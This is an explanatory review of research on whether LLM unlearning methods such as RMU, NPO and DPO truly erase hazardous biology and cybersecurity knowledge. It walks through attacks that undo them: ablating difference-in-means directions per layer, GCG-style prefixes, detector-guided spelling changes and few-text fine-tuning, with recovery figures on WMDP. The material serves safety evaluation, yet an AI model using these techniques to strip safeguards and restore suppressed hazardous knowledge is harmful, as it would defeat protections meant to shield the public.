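With $c = 300$, even an intact activation of length 10 would give a cosine above 0.999. The similarity rises with $c$ whether or not training has erased anything. Successful ablation is better evidence about $\epsilon$, because it shows the later layers can still use $\epsilon$ to answer questions.

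There are probably practical reasons why training stops before it removes the differences between tokens. Li and colleagues tried only 150, 300 or 500 updates, so if a model acquires the offset after about 200, few updates remain. More updates would also risk more damage to other abilities, since the same few layers process every text.

### The experiment on Zephyr-7B

Arditi and Chughtai (2024) first tested whether ablation undoes RMU in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal note from a few days of work. They posted it on the forum LessWrong in July 2024 without peer review. Arditi, who had led the work on refusal directions, ran all the experiments. They compared the original Zephyr-7B with the RMU version that Li and colleagues had released, which had unlearned hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity.

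Arditi and Chughtai ran a handful of hazardous prompts through the original and unlearned models and compared the activations at the last token. The activations diverged sharply from the input to layer 8 onwards, and a plot of activation length in the unlearned model had a clear bump at that point. The input to layer 8 is the output of layer 7, where RMU applies its forget loss. They concluded that in hazardous contexts the unlearned model adds to the residual stream a large random vector, which they called "junk".

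To estimate its direction, they used a difference in means, but between two models instead of two groups of prompts:

$$r \propto \mu_{\text{unlearned}} - \mu_{\text{original}},$$

where both averages come from the same hazardous prompts at the last token. The subject matter is identical on both sides and largely cancels. This avoids one problem with the refusal direction, where the two groups of prompts differed in topic as well as in the model's response. If unlearning really adds one constant vector, then $r$ points exactly along it.

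Arditi and Chughtai estimated one direction from biology prompts and another from cybersecurity prompts, and ablated both together. Before ablation, the unlearned model answered hazardous prompts with line breaks and disconnected words. After ablation, it wrote fluent sentences again, and its activations were closer to those of the original model. But the content of its answers often differed from the original model's. On one biology question, the original model gave a specific answer, while the ablated model wrote that no answer was known.

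They also ran the WMDP questions, because fluency alone would not show that the knowledge had survived. Ablation recovered about 71% of the accuracy lost on biology and about 45% of the accuracy lost on cybersecurity. Based on the scores Li and colleagues published, that is about 23 points on biology and only 7 on cybersecurity. Łucki and colleagues reported a biology accuracy of 54.2% after this ablation, which is a recovery of 70% of the lost accuracy based on their own baseline scores.

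The note describes no comparison with random directions, so it doesn't by itself rule out that deleting other directions would also have helped. But there was a reason to choose this direction, because the training objective should produce a large vector at the input to layer 8, and the bump appeared there. Removing that vector made the output fluent.

### The shallow part and the deep part

Arditi and Chughtai divide the effect of RMU into two parts. The shallow part is the loss of accuracy that disappears when ablation clears the junk from the residual stream. The deep part is the loss that remains, about 29% of the gap on biology and 55% on cybersecurity. They interpret the deep part as knowledge the model can't access even with a clean residual stream.

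They suggest that the deep part comes from repurposed neurons. RMU's training code changes the output weights of the MLP neurons but not their input weights. A neuron that fired on hazardous biology before unlearning still fires on it afterwards, but now outputs junk. Later layers may have needed its old output to answer the question, and ablation can't restore that output when it removes the junk.

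Whether anything is lost in this way depends on how training changed the output weights. Suppose a neuron originally wrote $(1, 2, 0)$ and the junk direction is the third axis. If training only added junk, so that the neuron now writes $(1, 2, 10)$, ablation restores $(1, 2, 0)$. If training also weakened the original output, so that the neuron writes $(0.2, 0.4, 10)$, ablation gives $(0.2, 0.4, 0)$, only a fifth of the original output. The gradient formula allows both outcomes because the $c\,u$ term adds junk and the $-h_t$ term works against the existing content. A larger $c$ should therefore favour full recovery.

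Arditi and Chughtai tested the hypothesis more directly in preliminary experiments, but the results were inconclusive. There are also simpler explanations for incomplete recovery. Ablation sets the activation's component along $r$ to zero instead of its normal value, and an estimate of $r$ from a few prompts may miss some of the offset.

The deep part is what one particular ablation fails to recover, so a better ablation could shrink it. Łucki and colleagues later closed the entire biology gap on the same model by ablating a separate direction at each layer. The knowledge behind the missing 29% was therefore mostly still usable, and losing the old neuron outputs can't have mattered much for the biology score. The name "deep" is misleading if it suggests that this knowledge was gone from the weights.

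### The reply from RMU's authors

RMU's developers replied in the comments under the post. One thanked Arditi and Chughtai and explained that the paper had mainly considered customers who fine-tune a model through a company's API, with the company applying unlearning afterwards. A later comment added that the paper had acknowledged the weakness to white-box attacks and demonstrated it with its fine-tuning experiment.

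Both points are fair. Such a customer can't ablate anything, so the experiment on Zephyr-7B doesn't show that RMU fails in the setting Li and colleagues designed it for. But whether the knowledge is still in the weights doesn't depend on who has access to them. Ablation is more informative on that question than fine-tuning on the forget texts, because it only deletes part of each activation, and the two directions it needs can hardly contain the answers to more than a thousand biology questions.

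The white-box tests that had seemed to favour RMU were poorly suited to detecting an offset. One used GCG, an attack that searches for a string of tokens to add to the end of a prompt so that the model gives a forbidden answer. GCG succeeded on the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. GCG chooses its tokens by following gradients, which measure how the output would change if a token changed. Dang and colleagues point out that $c\,u$ is the same whatever the tokens are, so when it dominates the activations, the gradients are close to zero and give the attack almost no guidance. GCG's failure is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

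Łucki and colleagues modified GCG to search for text that, placed before the question, would keep the offset from appearing. They optimised this text on six questions, and the best result raised accuracy on the biology questions from 29.9% to 53.9% without editing the weights or activations. This fits the idea of a trigger, since the same weights can answer many of the questions when different text precedes them.

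The first commenter also doubted whether RMU should still count as unlearning, and suggested calling it "circuit breaking", the name of a later method that extended RMU to more kinds of harm. Arditi replied that he thinks of refusal as a classifier in front of a model that keeps its abilities, whereas unlearning and circuit breaking should interfere with the abilities themselves. By this standard, his results put RMU closer to refusal, because certain subjects trigger it and ablating the direction restores much of the model's ability.

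### The same mechanism in Gemma-2-2B

*Fantastic Directions and Where to Find Them* (duahaulaplanh, 2026) repeats the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model without chat training. It adds the missing control with random directions and investigates what triggers the offset. The paper comes from an undergraduate thesis and, like the LessWrong post, has not been peer reviewed.

The student sampled 300 biology and 300 cybersecurity questions from WMDP and used 80% of them to compute differences in means between the unlearned and original models. This gave one candidate for each layer at each of the last five tokens. To choose among them, the student trained a linear probe to predict from the activations whether the model's output would be incoherent. The selection then followed the method that Arditi and colleagues had used for refusal, with the probe's score in place of the refusal score.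 The best biology and cybersecurity directions both came from layer 9, and the student averaged them into one shared direction. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Gemma-2-2B | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.8 | 34.9 | 49.7 |
| Unlearned model | 25.6 | 26.8 | 43.4 |
| Shared direction ablated | 50.6 | 32.2 | 47.3 |
| Random direction ablated | 25.2 | 26.7 | 43.7 |
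| Biology direction ablated | 50.4 | 29.5 | 47.3 |
| Cybersecurity direction ablated | 48.4 | 33.8 | 47.1 |

The note reports recovery shares of 74.2% on biology and 65.8% on cybersecurity for the shared direction. The shares calculated from its listed accuracies are slightly higher, at about 75% and 66%. The biology result is close to the 71% for Zephyr-7B, so the mechanism is not specific to one model. The cybersecurity share is much less certain, because unlearning lowered the cybersecurity score by only about 8 points.

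Ablating a random direction orthogonal to the shared one recovered almost nothing, so deleting an arbitrary direction is not enough. But a random direction is a weak control. A stronger control used the difference in means between the same two models on general harmful instructions, outside biology and cybersecurity. Ablating that direction recovered 26.6% of the biology gap, so the choice of prompts made a large difference.

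The directions came from the benchmark's own questions, but this probably inflated the result only slightly, because the student left out the answer options and a single averaged vector can hold little information about individual answers. The MMLU scores also show that unlearning was less precise here than in Zephyr-7B. RMU lowered MMLU by more than 6 points, and ablation restored about 4 of them, which suggests that the offset also appeared on ordinary questions.

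The biology and cybersecurity directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 at many layers. According to duahaulaplanh, this means that the model relies on a single mechanism for both subjects. But RMU's losses would produce similar directions anyway. If training used the same $u$ for both subjects, both offsets have the same target. If it used a separate $u$ for each, drawn in the way Li and colleagues describe, the two vectors would still be similar because all their entries are positive. The average product of two independent random numbers between 0 and 1 is 1/4, and the average square of one such number is 1/3, so the cosine similarity of two such vectors is about

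$$\frac{1/4}{1/3} = 0.75.$$

A value just above 0.8 is therefore only a little higher than two unrelated random targets would give.

To find the features that produce the offset, the student then calculated how a small change in the stream at layer 5 would affect the part along the shared direction at a later layer, and compared the result with the features of a sparse autoencoder. In the original model, the closest features were general ones, such as programming and statistical terms. In the unlearned model, they included words related to infectious diseases and terms from medical imaging. The retain loss should lead to this result, since the offset has to appear on biology texts but not on most others, and the original model already has features that detect biology. The result also supports half of the hypothesis about repurposed neurons, that components which respond to the hazardous subject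 now write the junk. It doesn't show whether those components lost their old function.

The feature analysis relies mainly on similarity, and the one direct test gave a weak result. Some biology features remained prominent after ablation, and duahaulaplanh removed the strongest, which concerned medical conditions and healthcare. Accuracy on biology rose from 50.6% to 51.7%, about 14 more correct answers out of 1,273. Accuracy on cybersecurity rose by 1.5 points, which is hard to explain if the feature specifically suppressed medical knowledge. The thesis note ends with a proposal, not yet tested, to add a training loss that would discourage a single offset.

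## How much accuracy ablation restores in RMU models

Ablating one or two directions recovered 71% of the lost biology accuracy in Zephyr-7B and about 75% in Gemma-2-2B. A peer-reviewed attack by Łucki and colleagues recovered all of the lost accuracy in Zephyr-7B. They used the same RMU model as Arditi and Chughtai and the same kind of difference in means, but they estimated a separate direction for every layer and used a much larger set of questions.

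### One direction per layer

The attack needs prompts on the hazardous topic that are not the benchmark questions themselves. Łucki and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o mini the abstracts of papers in the biology forget set and had it write about 10,000 four-option questions on them. They prepared a second set from the cybersecurity texts. They then ran the questions through the original and the unlearned model, recorded the output of each of the 32 layers and computed

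$$r_\ell \propto \mu_\ell^{\text{unlearned}} - \mu_\ell^{\text{original}}$$

for each layer $\ell$. While the unlearned model answers a benchmark question, the attack ablates $r_0$ from the output of layer 0, $r_1$ from the output of layer 1, and so on. The weights stay as they are.

The direction can differ between layers because later layers transform what RMU adds. Łucki and colleagues compared activations across the tokens of one hazardous question. At the output of layer 7, the tokens before a biological keyword were only moderately similar to one another. From the first piece of the keyword onwards, nearly all tokens had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with each other, apparently because RMU starts adding its offset at the keyword and continues for the tokens that follow. By layers 20 and 31, the similarity had fallen to about 0.3 for all tokens, so the vector added at layer 7 no longer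 describes the residual stream at those layers.

The averages also include tokens before the keyword, which have little or no offset. These tokens shrink the difference between the two means but don't change its direction, and ablation uses only the direction.

RMU models answer hazardous questions with gibberish, not a refusal, although Łucki and colleagues call the resulting direction a refusal direction. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a forum post that has not been peer reviewed, reports a clean ordinary refusal direction in only one of six models that had unlearned hazardous biology. That model was a variant of RMU, not the standard version.

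### The results

Łucki and colleagues tested the attack with plain questions and with questions inside the chat template. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with recovery shares calculated from it:

| Zephyr-7B | Biology | Biology, chat format | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4 | 63.5 | 42.6 | 41.8 |
| RMU model | 29.9 | 31.7 | 27.7 | 28.9 |
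| RMU model, ablated | 64.7 | 63.0 | 41.6 | 41.9 |
| Recovery share | 101 | 98 | 93 | 101 |

The plain-question figures come from the paper's main results table for biology and its counterpart for cybersecurity. An appendix table comparing ways of finding the directions lists 64.9% on biology and 41.2% on cybersecurity for the same attack. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which is too small to matter here.

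The 101% share on biology comes from a difference of 0.3 points, or about four questions out of 1,273, so it doesn't mean that the ablated model knows more biology than the original. The 93% share on cybersecurity comes from a shortfall of one point, or about 20 questions out of 1,987, which disappears in the chat format. The attack may leave a small real loss on cybersecurity, but these figures aren't enough to establish one.

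MMLU accuracy was 57.3% after the ablation, compared with 57.1% before it and 58.1% in the original model. Deleting 32 directions, one at each layer, therefore did no measurable damage to general knowledge. The attack uses every direction it computes, so a lucky choice among them can't explain the restored accuracy. The directions can't supply the answers either, even if some of the generated questions resemble benchmark questions, because each direction is an average over many questions.

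Some of the paper's other attacks did about as well as ablation on the RMU model, although they change the weights. Fine-tuning on 1,000 texts from the retain set also recovered all the lost biology accuracy. Fine-tuning on only five texts from the forget set raised accuracy to 62.4% on biology and 41.7% on cybersecurity. Pruning, which deletes a small share of the weights, raised the two scores to 54.0% and 41.8%.

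### Which layers matter

Ablating the directions at layers 5, 6 and 7, the only layers RMU changed, was enough to recover all the accuracy. Ablating the other 29 directions was unnecessary, as one would expect if the later layers still hold the knowledge.

Ablating only at layer 7 raised biology accuracy to 56.7%, which is 78% of the loss. Layer 7 is where RMU applies its forget loss, so it may seem odd that cleaning its output leaves about eight points missing. But by then some of the damage has already spread. If $x_6$ is the output of layer 5 and $x_7$ the output of layer 6, the output of layer 7 is

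$$x_8 = x_6 + f_6(x_6) + f_7(x_7).$$

If the retrained layer 5 adds an offset to $x_6$, layers 6 and 7 compute $f_6$ and $f_7$ from disturbed inputs, and their outputs can be wrong in many directions. Ablating $r_7$ from $x_8$ corrects only one of these directions, whereas ablating $r_5$ from $x_6$ gives layer 6 a nearly normal input and so prevents most of the later errors.

The offsets in layers 5 and 6 also don't have to point along RMU's random vector $u$. To lower the forget loss, training pushes neurons in layer 5 to write $u$ itself, which the residual stream carries to layer 7. It also pushes them to write other vectors that make neurons in layers 6 and 7 write more of $u$.

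This may explain why Arditi and Chughtai recovered less. They estimated their directions at the input to layer 8 and ablated them at every layer. These are the biology results for the different ablations of the same model:

| Ablation | Biology accuracy | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 0 |
| First principal component | 34.1 | 12 |
| Arditi and Chughtai's ablation, at every layer | 54.2 | 70 |
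| Layer 7's own direction, at layer 7 only | 56.7 | 78 |
| Each layer's own direction, at every layer | 64.7 | 101 |

Ablating the direction of the layer 7 offset at every layer worked slightly worse than ablating it once, though it should have worked better if the offsets in layers 5 and 6 lay along the same direction. Either the earlier offsets point elsewhere, or Arditi and Chughtai's estimate of the direction, which came from the last token of a handful of prompts, was too rough. Ablating Łucki and colleagues' layer 7 direction at every layer would help to separate these explanations, but they report no such test.

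The first principal component is the direction along which a set of activations varies most. Łucki and colleagues computed it from activations of the original and unlearned models, hoping the offset between the two would account for most of the variation. They first had to filter out a few tokens, such as the marker that opens a text and the first line breaks, because Zephyr-7B gives these tokens activations far from all others. Ablating the component barely raised accuracy on plain questions but brought it to 53.7% in the chat format.

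The plain-question result is a stronger control than a random direction, because the first principal component accounts for more of the variation than any other direction. Deleting it restored only four points of accuracy, so deleting a prominent component isn't enough by itself. But the control is imperfect, because the chat-format result suggests that this component can overlap with the suppression direction.

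### What remains of the deep part

In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai restored only part of the lost accuracy through ablation and attributed the remaining loss to a deeper mechanism. On biology, that loss was about ten points. Łucki and colleagues recovered those points from the same weights, so RMU had not erased the knowledge behind them.

The benchmark is large enough to detect even a moderate amount of erasure. If RMU had destroyed the knowledge behind 5% of the biology questions, all from those the original model answered correctly, accuracy would fall by 3.75 points, since guessing would still get a quarter of them right. After the full ablation, accuracy was 0.3 points above the original model's on plain questions and 0.5 points below it in the chat format. On cybersecurity, where the deep part had been 55% of the gap, the new ablation left 7% of the gap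 in one format and none in the other.

The missing ten points are more likely due to junk that Arditi and Chughtai's directions missed than to ablation setting the part of the activation along a direction to zero instead of its normal value. Setting it to zero can't have lowered accuracy much in this model, because Łucki and colleagues did the same and recovered all the lost accuracy.

Arditi and Chughtai's hypothesis about repurposed neurons is harder to rule out. Some neurons may have lost their old output, but the model can answer the questions without it, perhaps because other components supply the same information.

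Łucki and colleagues also found a way to keep the offset from appearing. They used the layer-7 direction as a detector and made small spelling changes to a question until no token's activation pointed strongly along it. On the altered biology questions, the RMU model came within 2.2 points of the original model, with no change to its weights or activations. Inserting characters without the detector had little effect. The same altered questions also raised the accuracy of an RMU version of Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model that wasn't used to choose the changes. In both models, much of the accuracy loss depends on whether the wording triggers the offset.

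An ablated model with a normal benchmark score might still write worse answers than the original. Arditi and Chughtai's ablated model wrote fluent answers that often differed from the original model's, and Łucki and colleagues tested their ablation only with multiple-choice questions. In their experiments with text placed before the question, some of the added text made the RMU model write coherent answers that were often wrong, and the text that restored the most accuracy did not always produce the most coherent answers.

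### Concept vectors instead of a random target

RMU's random vector represents no concept, so the original model makes little use of the direction that ablation deletes. In *Beyond Forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replaced the random vector with one that represents a concept such as truthfulness, positive sentiment or refusal. To find the vector for truthfulness, they trained a linear probe to tell truthful from untruthful answers by their activations, then scaled the probe's weights to a vector $v$ of length one.

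They proposed two training methods. Let $h^0$ be the original model's average activation on a forget text. Representational addition (RAd) trains the unlearned model's average activation towards

$$h^0 + c\,v,$$

and representational ablation (RAb) trains it towards

$$h^0 - c\,(v \cdot h^0)\,v.$$

Unlike RMU, RAd keeps the original activation $h^0$ in its target, which matters for recovery. If training reached the target exactly, ablating $v$ would give

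$$(h^0 + c\,v) - v\,\bigl(v \cdot (h^0 + c\,v)\bigr) = h^0 - v\,(v \cdot h^0).$$

This is the original average activation minus its component along $v$. If training reached the target perfectly, ablation would therefore undo RAd easily but could not undo RMU.

The second method, RAb, has a slightly misleading name, because it would train the model to ablate $v$ on forget texts only if $c = 1$. For the three concepts, Dang and colleagues set $c$ between 40 and 120 in Zephyr-7B. With $c = 50$, an original component of 0.5 along $v$ becomes $0.5 - 25 = -24.5$. RAb therefore also adds a large offset along one direction, but the offset's size and sign depend on the text.

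The concept vectors changed the models' behaviour as intended. For example, after unlearning through RAd with the refusal vector, a Llama-3 8B model refused every harmless test instruction, while the original refused 3.8% of them. Dang and colleagues then tried to undo the unlearning in eight versions of Zephyr-7B using Łucki and colleagues' attacks. For ablation, they estimated the directions once from biology questions and once from cybersecurity questions. Each cell gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, then on MMLU. The original Zephyr-7B scored 63.9 and 58.4.

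| Method and vector | Unlearned model | Ablated, directions from biology | Ablated, directions from cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAd, random | 26.8 / 55.9 | 62.8 / 57.4 | 63.0 / 57.6 |
| RAd, truthfulness | 29.7 / 54.9 | 62.8 / 57.6 | 62.1 / 58.0 |
| RAd, sentiment | 26.5 / 54.8 | 63.8 / 58.1 | 64.1 / 58.3 |
| RAd, refusal | 26.2 / 51.7 | 62.5 / 58.1 | 62.6 / 58.2 |
| RAb, random | 60.5 / 57.7 | 61.4 / 56.2 | 62.5 / 56.1 |
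| RAb, truthfulness | 39.8 / 52.0 | 54.4 / 51.2 | 59.3 / 54.7 |
| RAb, sentiment | 38.8 / 49.5 | 50.7 / 46.5 | 34.2 / 36.9 |
| RAb, refusal | 48.3 / 54.2 | 60.6 / 57.0 | 62.2 / 58.0 |

All four RAd models regained between 95% and 101% of the lost biology accuracy, as the formula suggests they should. MMLU accuracy also rose, by more than six points in the refusal model, so the offset had been lowering accuracy on ordinary questions too. Directions from biology and cybersecurity worked about equally well. Dang and colleagues had trained on both subjects together with the same vector, so both should have nearly the same offset.

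Fine-tuning on five biology forget texts was a much less reliable test. It left the RAd truthfulness model at 25.3% on biology, below its score before the attack, while ablation restored the same model to 62.8%. A developer who had tried only this fine-tuning could have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that both methods may only mask knowledge, and they say they do not claim to erase it.

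The RAb results are more mixed. The random version had hardly unlearned anything, so its high score after ablation is uninformative. Ablating directions from biology restored 61% of the lost accuracy in the truthfulness version and 79% in the refusal version. Directions from cybersecurity restored 81% and 89%, respectively.

The exception is RAb with the sentiment vector. With directions from cybersecurity, every other model reached between 59.3% and 64.1% on biology, but this one fell from 38.8% to 34.2%. Dang and colleagues do not explain the result. Ablation also lowered this model's MMLU score from 49.5% to 36.9%, which indicates general damage, so the low biology score is not good evidence of erasure. With directions from biology, the same model rose to 50.7% on biology, so at least part of the missing knowledge was still there.

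One possible cause is that RAb's offset is proportional to $v \cdot h^0$, which may be positive on some texts and negative on others. The offsets then partly cancel in the average, and the difference in means may point in another direction that the model needs. The sentiment version also had the largest $c$ of the three concept versions (120, compared with 50 and 40), which may have disturbed the model more widely. Nobody has tested either explanation.

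Dang and colleagues also tried changing the target during training. With one fixed random vector, RAd lowered average accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions from 54.4% to 26.5%. When they drew a new random vector at every step, accuracy fell only to 53.1%, and the activations had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the originals. The updates pulled in different directions and largely cancelled out. A developer therefore can't protect this kind of unlearning from ablation just by randomising the target at each step, because the method needs a constant direction to work.

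## Ablation on models unlearned with gradient-based losses

RMU leaves a direction to ablate because its forget loss trains activations towards one vector. Most other unlearning methods lower the probability of the answers the model should forget, without constraining its activations. Ablation recovers some of the lost accuracy in several of these models, but less consistently than in RMU models, and it sometimes damages the model.

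### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

Ordinary training makes the prediction loss $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ small, where $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the correct continuation $y$ of a text $x$. Gradient ascent reverses the sign on the forget set, so that training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \text{average over } F \text{ of } \log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

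This loss has no lower limit. Reducing a probability from 10% to 1% lowers it by 2.3, and so does reducing the probability from 1% to 0.1%, although the model had practically stopped giving the answer by then. The pressure on a forgotten answer doesn't fade either. If $z_y$ is the logit of an unwanted token and $p_y$ its probability, then

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p_y.$$

The slope is 0.1 when the model gives the token a probability of 90%, and 0.99 when it gives it 1%. Training therefore pushes hardest on tokens the model no longer predicts. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call the result "catastrophic collapse" in *Negative Preference Optimization*. When they used gradient ascent to make a model forget some of the 200 fictitious authors in the TOFU benchmark, the model's general performance quickly fell to zero and it began to write gibberish.

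Gradient difference (GradDiff) adds ordinary training on the retain set. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, treats both methods as cases of one weighted update. If $g_F$ and $g_R$ are the gradients of the prediction loss on the forget and retain sets, each step moves the weights along

$$(1 - c)\,g_F - c\,g_R.$$

Gradient ascent has $c = 0$ and GradDiff has $c = 0.5$. GradDiff therefore weights its two gradients equally, but if one is longer, it dominates the step.

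In some models, the retain term isn't enough to prevent collapse. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), Zephyr-7B scored between 24% and 25% on cybersecurity questions after unlearning the subject with gradient ascent, GradDiff or NPO, but its MMLU accuracy also fell from 58.6% to about 25%, so it was guessing on both. On Qwen2.5-14B, GradDiff was much more selective, lowering cybersecurity accuracy from 58.3% to 24.5% and MMLU only from 78.8% to 72.6%.

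### NPO and its retain term

NPO changes the forget loss so that the pressure fades as the model forgets. Let $p_0$ be the probability the original model gives to the same answer, and let $\rho = p_\theta(y \mid x) / p_0(y \mid x)$ be the fraction of it that remains. With the retain term that Łucki and colleagues added, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\underset{F}{\text{average}}\,\log\bigl(1 + \rho^{\beta}\bigr) \;-\; \alpha\,\underset{R}{\text{average}}\,\log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

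The forget term can't fall below zero, and its gradient is the gradient from gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

$$\frac{2\rho^{\beta}}{1 + \rho^{\beta}}.$$

The weight is 1 at the start, when $\rho = 1$, and approaches 0 as $\rho$ does. $\beta$ controls how soon this happens. With $\beta = 1$, an answer whose probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value has a weight of about 0.02, so it has almost no effect on training. Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO turns into gradient ascent as $\beta$ approaches zero.

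Łucki and colleagues used $\beta = 0.05$, which gives the same answer a weight of 89%. The weight drops below half only when the probability has fallen by a factor of about 3.5 billion, so their version of NPO stays close to gradient ascent for much of the training. This may be one reason their pilot models collapsed without a retain term. They set $\alpha = 0.5$ in the final models.

### DPO refusal training as a comparison

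Łucki and colleagues wanted to know whether unlearning does more than ordinary safety training, so they also trained a model to refuse questions on the same topics. They used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers to one prompt. The loss rewards the model for raising the probability of the chosen answer $y_w$ relative to the rejected answer $y_l$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{average of } \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_0(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

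where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$. For generated questions on hazardous topics, the chosen answer was one of 80 refusal sentences and the rejected answer was the correct option. For harmless questions it was the other way round. Deleting the term for the chosen answer turns DPO into the forget term of NPO, up to a constant factor. DPO thus trains the model towards a refusal, while NPO only trains it away from the correct answer.

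The comparison is useful because few people would expect a model to lose knowledge when it learns to refuse. If ablation recovers only part of the accuracy in the DPO model, partial recovery alone is not a sign that knowledge is gone.

### Why a loss on outputs need not create one offset

RMU's loss contains the vector $c\,u$, and every forget token moves towards it. A loss on outputs contains no such vector. To see where it does push the activations, let $h$ be the last residual-stream vector before the model predicts a token, and let $w_k$ be the row of the final matrix that produces the logit of token $k$. Leaving aside the rescaling before that matrix, gradient ascent on the answer $y$ moves $h$ along

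$$\sum_k p_k\,w_k - w_y.$$

This push points away from the answer's own vector $w_y$ and towards a weighted average of the vectors for all tokens, so its direction differs for each answer. Suppose A, B, C and D are correct equally often, and the model always gives the correct letter the same probability and splits the rest evenly among the other three. The four pushes then add up to zero, so the letters alone don't push the model towards adding the same vector to every question.

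A shared offset can still develop. Adding a vector that raises the logit of some meaningless token lowers the probability of every correct answer, and this may be easier to learn than a separate change for each fact. A shared offset is more likely with DPO, because the refusal sentences begin with a limited range of words, and a vector that favours those words lowers the loss on every hazardous question.

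Evidence is mixed on whether a few directions capture what NPO changes in a model. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) argues that NPO moves probability from the forgotten answer to related ones, so a model may express the same information in other words. This implies that the probability moves to different answers depending on the question. However, *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) found strong shifts along the main directions of variation in the final activations of NPO models, even on MMLU questions unrelated to the forget set. A few directions may therefore capture much of what NPO changes, but if the change affects all inputs, the model may have come to depend on those directions.

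RMU and the output-based methods seem to affect activations differently. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) measured how activations change when a question no longer names its subject, and how consistent that change is across questions. These measures distinguished RMU from gradient ascent and DPO even when the models' written answers scored similarly. They tested recovery by adding vectors to the activations, not by ablation.

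### Biology results on Zephyr-7B

Łucki and colleagues ablated one direction at each layer of their NPO and DPO models, as they had done with RMU. The original model scored 64.4% on biology and 58.1% on MMLU. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after ablation, with recovery shares calculated from it:

| | Biology before | Biology after | Recovery share | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
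| RMU | 29.9 | 64.7 | 101 | 57.1 | 57.3 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 45.1 | 45 | 52.1 | 45.6 |
| DPO | 27.9 | 50.7 | 62 | 49.7 | 46.7 |

Ablation recovered less than half of the NPO model's lost biology accuracy and lowered its general knowledge score (MMLU) by 6.5 points, so the gain can't come from a general improvement. With the chat format, ablation recovered similar shares of the lost accuracy, 48% for NPO and 65% for DPO.

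These numbers depend on how the directions are estimated. An appendix lists 56.1% for DPO with directions from the same pair of models, which would make its share 77%. The paper doesn't explain why this differs from 50.7%. Estimating the directions for NPO from other texts raised its score to 49.4%, a share of 57%. Ablation can therefore recover more than the 45% in the main results.

The effect was also less concentrated in a single layer than in RMU. Ablating RMU's layer-7 direction only at layer 7 recovered 78% of the lost accuracy. In the NPO and DPO models, Łucki and colleagues tried layers 0, 7, 15, 23 and 31 one at a time. Layer 15 gave the best result, about 38% accuracy, or 24% of the lost accuracy recovered for NPO and 28% for DPO. They conclude that all layers can detect dangerous inputs to some extent. Ablating the first principal component instead did not significantly improve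 biology accuracy and lowered MMLU by about 10 points, so ablating an arbitrary prominent direction isn't enough.

### Cybersecurity results

Łucki and colleagues trained separate NPO and DPO models to unlearn cybersecurity. NPO lowered accuracy on cybersecurity questions from 42.6% to 32.7%. Ablating a direction at every layer lowered it further to 23.4%, and MMLU accuracy dropped from 55.2% to 25.6%. Both scores are at the level of guessing, so the ablation had severely damaged the model's general abilities, and the low cybersecurity score doesn't show what the model still knew.

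Ablating a single direction at layer 15, found with principal component analysis, did not cause this damage. Accuracy rose 2.3 points to 35.0%, and MMLU stayed at 55.4%. That gain is about 46 questions out of 1,987, a recovery share of 23%. The DPO model's accuracy rose from 33.5% to 36.9% with ablation at every layer, a recovery share of 37%.

The collapse may have happened because the difference in means for NPO contained something the model uses on all texts, and setting it to zero at 32 layers in a row destroyed the model's ability to answer anything. Applying the affine correction could test this explanation.

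### Six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B

A forum post from 2026 extends the comparison to more methods. It did not go through peer review. This is the same post that found a clean refusal direction in only one of six models. Its author took six existing versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all of which had unlearned hazardous biology. Besides RMU, NPO and GradDiff, they included three less familiar methods:

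- ILU-RMU adds a penalty to RMU that should keep unlearning effective when someone later fine-tunes the model. According to *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025), the penalty can use a single fine-tuning dataset unrelated to the forget set.
- NPO-ILU adds the same kind of penalty to NPO.
- IDK-AP trains the model to answer forget-set questions with variants of "I don't know" while preserving its answers to other questions.

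The author adapted the method from *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, taking the difference in means between the unlearned and original models on forget-set prompts. For the four methods that train on outputs, the author tried 16 combinations of layer and way of averaging over tokens. The original model scored 73.2% on biology. These are the results in per cent, with each unlearned model's MMLU score before any intervention:

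| Method | MMLU | Biology, unlearned | Biology, best ablation | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 62.5 | 28.0 | 53.9 | 57 |
| ILU-RMU | 65.3 | 34.3 | 57.9 | 61 |
| NPO | 54.6 | 26.6 | 56.4 | 64 |
| IDK-AP | 47.3 | 34.9 | 42.1 | 19 |
| GradDiff | 24.9 | 26.4 | none confirmed | – |
| NPO-ILU | 54.7 | 27.2 | none confirmed | – |

The author repeated the ablations with a matched control direction and several random ones, and none of these caused significant recovery. MMLU stayed flat after ablation. NPO gained almost 30 points, while choosing the best of 16 attempts would add about two points on average for a model that only guesses.

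Here NPO had a slightly higher recovery share than RMU, without the loss on MMLU that Łucki and colleagues observed. Output-based unlearning therefore does not always resist ablation better than RMU does. But the NPO model writes incoherent text whatever the prompt, so it is unclear what its restored multiple-choice score means.

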